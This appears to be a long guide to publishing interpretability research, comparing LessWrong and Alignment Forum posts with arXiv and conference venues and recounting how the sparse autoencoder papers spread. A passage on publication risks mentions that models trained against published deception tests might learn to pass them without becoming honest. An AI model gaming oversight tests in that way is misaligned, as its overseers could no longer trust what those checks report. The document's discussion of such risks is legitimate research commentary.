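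The study used a broad definition of interpretability, including research on models' behaviour and limitations. Its results are therefore better evidence about the academic audience for interpretability in general than about demand for a new circuit or autoencoder.

Researchers who use language models in fields outside NLP rarely try to explain the models' internal components. Calderon and Reichart (2024) report this in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, for which they used a language model to select and classify about 2,000 relevant papers from over 14,000. Researchers in other fields often chose SHAP and LIME, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Calderon and Reichart think this is probably because the software is easy to use. An author who hopes to reach doctors or social scientists may gain more from releasing a simple tool than from changing venue.

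Nobody seems to have counted how often academic papers cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's own citation ranking counts links from other LessWrong posts, and dates from late 2023 according to a reply to *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*. The colour-coded citations in Barez and colleagues' survey don't provide a count either, because one colour covers both blog posts and preprints.

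Citing a post has also been awkward. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that there was no easy support for citing posts, and in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student asked how to justify using the site in a dissertation. Someone replied that it depends on the post, since some resemble news reports and others resemble unreviewed papers. Some academics presumably read posts they never cite, so even an accurate citation count would understate the forums' influence.

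### Threads, newsletters and talks

Many readers first learn of a result through a summary. After Nanda's thread about the modular addition network went viral on Twitter, the work circulated widely among academic interpretability researchers, though it had not yet been accepted at a conference or posted to arXiv. The complaints about reinvented methods and Belinkov's invitation to submit to NLP venues also appeared on Twitter, so it was one of the few places where safety researchers and academics regularly met.

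Newsletters and link collections can also carry work between groups. One LessWrong commenter shared an essay about blogs and scholarship after finding it in a list of links by the economist Tyler Cowen. There are no good figures on how much interpretability work spreads this way, and a thread's view count doesn't show how many people opened the paper or understood its caveats.

Talks and podcasts reach people who may never read the original. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the introduction described a field that had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Such an interview can attract newcomers but is less useful for checking an experiment. At an academic talk, the audience can ask questions, and the speaker can quickly find out what needs explaining. Saphra and Wiegreffe, for example, used their slides to ask people to raise their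 hands if they identified with the NLP or the mechanistic community.

All of these need something permanent to link to. A thread can bring a thousand academics to a forum post, but they still have to be able to understand the post.

### Should safety researchers write for academics?

David Krueger, a computer science academic who works on AI safety, thought many safety researchers outside universities and the big labs were neglecting this audience. His *Publish or perish* condensed several conversations with them into one. The researchers said that writing papers was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger replied that they were missing strangers with useful expertise, at a time when machine learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. They then said they didn't know how to write papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded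 that funders should require work that outsiders could follow.

Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing creates a moat. Anyone who wants to work on the topic has to approach the people already working on it, and nobody more skilled can make those people's work obsolete. Krueger wasn't accusing anyone of planning this. A commenter thought the explanation was simply that people find academic writing boring and so exaggerate its downsides.

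Some replies described how academics react to forum posts. One person had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some of them had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, while others couldn't judge the argument because it wasn't tied closely enough to code or mathematics. A mainstream machine learning researcher often found LessWrong posts harder to understand than papers, but said authors could avoid the trouble of conferences by using arXiv.

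Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed that nearly everyone was making the same mistake. He argued that someone who can write a machine learning paper can also write a blog post without safety jargon, and that academics might be about as likely to read it, since plenty of conference papers get few readers. If a result needs to look like a paper and be citable, a preprint is enough and doesn't require peer review. Byrnes thought that for some projects, getting into a conference would halve the research people did and shared with their own community, and that the loss would be greater if it changed what they chose to study.

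Over two years of full-time work, Byrnes published no peer-reviewed alignment papers and instead wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them questions about their papers and asked for comments on drafts that discussed their work. Byrnes was confident that this had introduced far more neuroscientists to the ideas than spending the same time on journal articles would have. One author said Byrnes might be the first person to have read their paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and the reviewers.

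Another commenter objected that publication is a public good. Suppose that writing a paper costs its author $c$, brings the author a benefit $b$ and brings everyone else a benefit $B$. An author who considers only their own interests will write it if $b>c$, but it is worthwhile overall if $b+B>c$. Authors will therefore skip some papers that should exist. But Byrnes's main cost also falls on other people. If writing the paper displaces research that would have been worth $L$ to them, the condition becomes

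$$b+B>c+L$$

The two sides mostly disagree about how $B$ compares with $L$, and nobody has measured either. The commenter also pointed out that Byrnes had a PhD and was unusually active in contacting people, so a beginner who copied the method might get fewer replies. But they agreed that a preprint is a good place to start.

Krueger's case is stronger for interpretability than for most safety research, because the subject already has academic readers and its experiments fit the usual form of a paper. Byrnes's lower-effort options also suit it, although under its newer rules arXiv no longer accepts unreviewed arguments about research priorities.

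### Jobs, degrees and grants

Most writing about career credit is opinion. One commenter on Krueger's post claimed that researchers who don't publish formally are shut out of academic jobs, funding and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, gave a milder account in an April 2023 forum post. They described publications as academics' most important career resource, and wrote that traditional academia usually doesn't count a blog post as research, however good it is. They thought publishing was the most obvious way for newcomers to get noticed by an organisation.

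Forum posts also don't count under some formal rules. For example, a widely read post doesn't help its author qualify as an ICLR reviewer, so it doesn't exempt the author from the conference's limit on newcomers.

Philanthropies linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Training programmes such as MATS bring in people from outside machine learning. Someone seeking a place or a grant from safety organisations or their funders may benefit more from a clear post that people there read than from a workshop paper that they don't. This funding also explains Krueger's complaint that some people had little reason to write for academics.

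Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" partly because it excited students and grants were available. Researchers could appeal more to students and funders by relabeling work they already did.

Influence and formal credit can differ widely. In the discussion of Krueger's post, people argued about the economist Robin Hanson, who had about 100 academic publications, two books and some 3,000 blog posts. One longtime reader thought the posts were obviously the larger contribution, and that hardly anyone influenced by Hanson could name his papers. Another replied that Hanson also accepted the discipline of formal publication, and wondered what would happen to rigour if people published only on blogs. Since Hanson had papers too, his example offers little reassurance to a student who has only written posts. Students who want a post to count towards a degree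 should ask their department first.

### When a wide audience could do harm

In their post, Hobbhahn and Chan worried that reaching more readers could sometimes be a disadvantage, because some interpretability findings could help people make AI more capable faster than they help make it safe. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing findings with high potential for misuse to a few trusted people first. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post as an example of people opposing publication, though it recommended restricting only some findings.

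They described three ways the harm could happen. A finding might directly improve a model. It might inspire someone else's improvement, and they knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that the induction heads article had been a core motivation. Or a tool that shows what a model has learned might let engineers test changes faster. They conceded that interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities by then, but thought this might only be because it didn't work very well yet.

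They were also cautious because nobody can reliably withdraw something from the internet, and because a few findings probably matter far more than all the rest. Publishing five minor results without causing harm is therefore little evidence that a major one is safe to publish. Another worry was that companies might train models against published tests for deception, which could teach the models to pass those tests without becoming honest.

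Hobbhahn and Chan ranked the channels by how far they spread a result, from a private document through a forum post and an arXiv preprint to a conference paper. They thought that, of all the public venues, the forums probably had the highest share of readers who cared about alignment. But a popular post can also reach readers outside that audience, as Nanda's did.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares praised interpretability research but wanted people to keep discussing whether some of it should be closed. Another researcher argued that the safety benefits and the risks come from the same knowledge. This researcher thought that detecting deception reliably might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand roughly as good as GPT-2, and that anyone with that understanding could probably also build much better models.

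Nanda thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice of venue, and that a project was probably the wrong one if publishing its results would do harm. Nanda also wanted a large, open field and feared that secrecy would paralyse it. Other critics pointed out that far more people worked on capabilities than on interpretability, so sharing results should help the smaller group more. One added that interpretability is partly software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, so a tool kept private misses those improvements.

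The evidence on both sides is thin. Two papers inspired by induction heads show that the mechanism is real, but not how much it sped up AI progress. Interpretability has also become more useful since 2023. Anthropic's workspace paper, for instance, turned its findings into a training method. The method was meant to improve models' behaviour, but results like this make it harder to assume that interpretability doesn't affect how companies build models.

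It is also unclear how limited circulation would work beyond a single organisation. A supporter who was asked about this had no good answer, especially for independent researchers. The supporter imagined a version of arXiv or LessWrong where authors choose their readers and the readers promise not to use the work for capabilities, but couldn't picture it succeeding. Any such circle would create the moat that Krueger described, because newcomers would need to know its members to learn what they had found.

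Few authors will face this decision. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that publishing another example of a known kind of circuit was very low-risk, and the same reasoning should apply to most replications and negative results. They told beginners without a mentor not to worry much about a first project, and advised anyone with a serious concern to ask a more experienced researcher before posting.

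## Taking one result through several channels

An author can usually post a finding on LessWrong, put a preprint on arXiv, present a short version at a workshop and publish the full paper at a conference. The big conferences allow this sequence. Authors mostly get into trouble by promoting a paper while it is under review or by submitting it to two archival venues at once.

### Posting before and during anonymous review

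NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but they no longer require authors to keep the work secret. NeurIPS accepts papers that are already online under their authors' names, whether on arXiv, a personal website or social media. ICLR allows earlier versions on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)", which should include forums. ICML also lets authors give talks about a paper during review.

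The submitted copy still has to be anonymous. ICML forbids it from mentioning the non-anonymous version and tells authors to leave out links to public code repositories. If a forum post links to the author's code on GitHub, reviewers will need an anonymised copy. ICML also tells reviewers not to search online for their assigned papers, and to read each paper at least once before looking up related work.

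Promotion is riskier. ICML forbids authors to advertise the work as an ICML submission between submission and decision. NeurIPS doesn't want public copies to carry the words "Under review at NeurIPS", and it may treat "aggressive advertising" as a violation of anonymity, though it doesn't define "aggressive". One forum post that explains the result without naming the conference is probably safe, but repeated threads aimed at the few people likely to review the paper might not be.

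ACL used to be much stricter about preprints. In 2018 it introduced an anonymity period, which ran from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. ACL rejected any paper that was posted or updated as a non-anonymous preprint during that time. A team that finished a paper two weeks before the deadline therefore had to choose between submitting it and sharing it. Critics argued that the rule mostly hurt early-career researchers, since established ones were under less pressure to publish quickly. It must also have put off people who were used to posting results as soon as they had them.

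ACL dropped the restriction in time for its February 2024 deadline, but warned authors not to overpublicise their papers, because it still wants reviewers who can vouch for a paper without knowing who wrote it. At EACL 2026, authors who committed not to post a preprint until review was over were eligible for special awards and got priority if their paper was borderline, but faced desk rejection if they broke the commitment. That priority could be worth waiting for if an author is unknown and isn't worried about someone else publishing first.

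### Submitting to two venues at once

None of these conferences will review a paper that is also under review at another archival venue. BlackboxNLP allows dual submission if the other venue does too, but this is of little use when the big conferences don't. ACL Rolling Review's ban covers refereed, archival workshops as well as conferences and journals. *Important Dates*, from the ACL student workshop (ACL SRW), also rules out papers under review at the main conference. It allows accepted non-archival papers to be submitted elsewhere, as long as the other venue has a similar policy.

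Submitting a paper to a workshop without published proceedings doesn't count as a second submission at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. It is usually safer to submit to the workshop first. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues write in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that workshops are not for work already published at machine learning conferences or work in the main NeurIPS programme. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited papers from ICML's main track this year, but other workshops may not.

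Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but the rejection may be public. ICLR treats rejected papers as non-archival but keeps them online with their reviews and, after the decision, their authors' names. NeurIPS gives authors two weeks after a rejection to decide whether to make the paper public.

Splitting one project into several papers is also risky. This year ICML introduced a policy against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on a theme. Authors have to cite their own related submissions and attach anonymised copies. If they don't, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the chairs to reject everything they submitted. NeurIPS chairs may reject both of two overlapping papers if publishing one would leave too little new in the other.

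### Whether others have to cite a forum post

Anyone who builds on a post should cite it. NeurIPS requires authors to cite any paper that influenced theirs, and ICML has a similar rule for publications that had a significant influence. Neither conference explains whether a forum post is a "paper" or a "publication", but an author who knowingly left one out would have a hard time defending the omission.

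The rules matter more when two groups independently reach the same result. Each venue excuses authors from comparing their paper with very recent work, but venues define "recent" differently.

| Venue | Work that authors needn't fully compare with | Unreviewed work |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026, 66 days before the deadline | arXiv papers count like published ones |
| ICML 2026 | Public for less than two months before the deadline | The same limit applies |
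| ICLR 2026 | Published at a peer-reviewed venue in the two months before the deadline | No comparison required, however old the work is |
| ACL Rolling Review | Out for less than three months before the deadline | The same limit applies |

An author who has only written a forum post has the least protection against going uncited at ICLR. ICLR encourages authors to cite unreviewed work they know about, but it excuses them for not knowing about papers that are only on arXiv, and reviewers can't reject a submission for omitting a comparison with those papers. A forum post presumably counts for no more than a preprint.

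At NeurIPS, a preprint from February 2026 counted as prior work for a paper submitted in May, but a forum post from February might not have, and the area chair would have had to decide. ICML's wording, which refers to work "made public", seems to include posts. An author who expects competition is safer turning the post into a preprint at least two or three months before the next big deadline.

Researchers can also establish the date of a claim by submitting to ICLR, without posting to arXiv. Submissions appear publicly on OpenReview, which supplies a citation with the title, year and URL but no authors, so others can cite a paper while it is still anonymous. But weak papers stay on the site too.

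### The sparse autoencoder papers

Sparse autoencoders for language models went from a forum post to a conference in 17 months. On 13 December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The researchers generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, and found that a very simple autoencoder could recover those features. They had only incomplete results for a small language model, but posted early so that others could start using the method.

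Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs posted replications on the forum in June 2023. They and their co-authors Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Sharkey put *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on arXiv on 15 September. Sharkey was the only person who co-wrote both the interim report and the paper.

The paper had much better evidence, drawn from real activations in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score how interpretable a feature was, the researchers had one language model write an explanation of the feature based on text that activated it. Another model then used the explanation to predict how active the feature would be on other text, and more accurate predictions earned a higher score. The autoencoders' features scored higher than directions found by older methods such as principal component analysis. The researchers also used the features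 to locate what caused the model's behaviour on one language task, more precisely than they could with earlier ways of dividing up activations.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own site on 4 October 2023, 19 days after Cunningham and colleagues posted their preprint. Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, which readers could browse in an interactive display. ICLR accepted the Cunningham paper in January 2024 and held the conference in May.

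Forum readers saw the idea nine months before arXiv readers and 17 months before the ICLR meeting, but the evidence they saw was mainly a test on artificial data. The researchers spent the months before the arXiv release gathering evidence from real language models, so the delay was only partly due to the slower channel. Peer review took another four months and left the paper's central claims unchanged.

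Cunningham and colleagues posted the preprint about two weeks before ICLR's deadline. Under ACL's old rule, an ACL conference with the same deadline would have rejected the paper because of the preprint.

Later papers on sparse autoencoders usually cite Cunningham and colleagues together with Anthropic's article, and cite the interim report less often. Citation counts can't show how much ICLR added, because databases commonly combine the preprint and the conference paper. They also can't show whether a lab's website is a better channel than arXiv, because Anthropic had more computing power, people who could build the interactive display, and many readers who already knew its earlier work on superposition. The two works came out so close together that anyone who took up the method that autumn could have read both. Within a year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained much larger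 autoencoders, and each would probably have noticed the idea through any of these channels.

The clearest benefit of posting early was attracting collaborators. Cunningham and Riggs replicated a tentative forum post and then helped turn it into a conference paper. An author without colleagues could hope for the same, but most posts are never replicated, and this one addressed a problem that Anthropic had just made prominent.

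None of these publications settled how useful sparse autoencoders are. DeepMind's team moved away from them in 2025 after disappointing results in its tests on harmful prompts, and the ICML study of probes reached similar conclusions. Others have continued to work on them, including Anthropic, whose June 2026 update includes a note on a new variant, turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, and describes the method as a valuable tool.

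Almost three years later, researchers are also still examining the automated explanations that Cunningham and colleagues relied on in their accepted 2024 paper. For *DECODE* (2026), three people with interpretability experience looked for failures in the explanations of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They judged some features by hand, and software extended their judgements to the rest. Three experts are too few to establish how often explanations fail.

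### Releasing a paper and a forum summary together

Authors who have already finished a paper don't need to start with a tentative post. In June 2026, DeepMind's interpretability team put a paper on arXiv and summarised it on the Alignment Forum. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) linked to the paper above the overview in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma (and why it matters)*, so readers could go straight to it. Eight of the paper's 14 authors appear in the post's byline.

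Releasing a preprint and a forum post together takes little extra time. Academics get a paper they can cite, and forum readers get a shorter account and a place to comment. However, the authors can't use comments on an early draft to decide which experiments to run, although they can still revise the preprint.

A forum post can also stand on its own. Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, lists the team's post on negative results with sparse autoencoders alongside conference papers on a personal website, with the forum's address in place of a venue name. This works well for Conmy, whose list also includes an ICML spotlight, but less well for an author with no other publications.

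### Plans for an author without an institution

Suppose an unaffiliated author finishes running experiments in mid-December 2026. The author has an arXiv endorsement, can submit two papers a month there, and has never published at a major conference. The table gives a reasonable plan for each of three kinds of result. The hours are rough estimates for one careful person and don't include the research.

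| Result | Step | Approximate date | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week negative result | LessWrong post | 20 December 2026 | 10 |
| | Four-page workshop paper | 1 February 2027 | 20 |
| New method with strong baselines | ICML paper and arXiv preprint | By 22 January 2027 | 120 |
| | Forum summary | When arXiv announces the preprint | 8 |
| | Replies to reviewers | Late March 2027 | 25 |
| Long study of one model | Draft to a few specialists | Early January 2027 | 10 |
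| | Full article on the author's own site, with a forum summary | Mid-February 2027 | 60 |
| | arXiv version | March 2027 | 10 |
| | Shorter paper for TMLR | May 2027 | 80 |

A negative result should go to a forum first. If the author tried a published method for steering a model's behaviour on two open models and it did nothing useful, a reader may spot a wrong setting or a missing control within days. If nobody does, the author can add any checks commenters suggested and send a short paper to a workshop.

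ICLR's workshops are the next opportunity. ICLR suggests a paper deadline of 1 February and requires workshops to announce decisions by 26 February and put accepted papers on OpenReview. An accepted paper therefore gets a public page that people can cite, without an arXiv submission. The author still needs to find a workshop that welcomes negative results, and if there isn't one, the post may be enough.

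A broader result would justify more work. If the method failed on six models and the author could explain why, the result might suit TMLR or the negative-results category at NeurIPS, though either could take another hundred hours or more. A replication of an established finding about language could go to BlackboxNLP's reproducibility track if the workshop runs it again next summer. If another researcher finds that the failure came from a bug, the author can correct the post and stop there.

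Suppose the result is a new method, such as a way to detect deception from a model's activations that beats a well-tuned linear probe on four open models. Conference reviewers readily understand this kind of result, and other groups may be close to it, so the author should submit to a conference and post the preprint at about the same time. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives the deadline as 22 January and the location as Rio de Janeiro. The new policies are worth reading before submitting, since the rules on preprints may have changed this year.

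The January preprint comes too late to count as prior work for other ICML papers if the two-month limit still applies. It would count for NeurIPS papers in May if NeurIPS again sets its cut-off around 1 March. The author can post the forum summary as soon as the preprint is out, without mentioning ICML. The author could also send a short version to a non-archival ICLR workshop in February and perhaps get comments before ICML's reviews arrive.

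ICML also suits someone with little money, because this year it didn't require authors to travel. NeurIPS required at least one author of each paper to register for in-person attendance and wanted someone to present the poster. If ICML rejects the paper on 3 May because of its presentation, the author can submit it to NeurIPS. If the evidence was too weak, the author can take more time and send it to TMLR.

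If properly tuning the linear probe baseline removes most of the advantage, the author has a smaller result, and a workshop paper would be a better use of January than a rushed conference submission. An author who can't find an endorser should still submit to ICML, and can put the preprint on OSF or Zenodo in the meantime. ACL's conferences are harder to reach alone because ACL Rolling Review (2026) now requires a qualified reviewer or chair from every submission. It introduced the rule after authors with no available publication record accounted for 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May.

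A six-month study of how one open model keeps track of dates in a story might fill 60 pages. Conference reviewers would probably ask why this model matters, and the page limit would push much of the evidence into an appendix. A long article can keep the evidence together, and the author can ask two or three specialists to read a draft first, which provides some of the checking that a lab's researchers get from colleagues. An accompanying forum post should explain the main finding in a page or two, because few people will start with the full article.

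One arXiv paper is better than a series because it uses only one of the author's submissions and gives readers the whole argument in one place. Splitting the study into several conference papers would also invite complaints that each contributes too little. A good TMLR submission would be a self-contained paper on the claim that readers have found most convincing or useful. As a single-author paper, it would use half of the author's annual TMLR submission limit.

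If the same mechanism turns up in three other models, the author has a more general claim and could aim for a main conference instead. A theorem about when such a mechanism must appear could make the work suitable for the Alignment Journal, and the arXiv version would already meet its preprint requirement. If the specialists who read the draft in January doubt the central explanation, the author should spend the next 80 hours testing it on the model before writing anything for TMLR.
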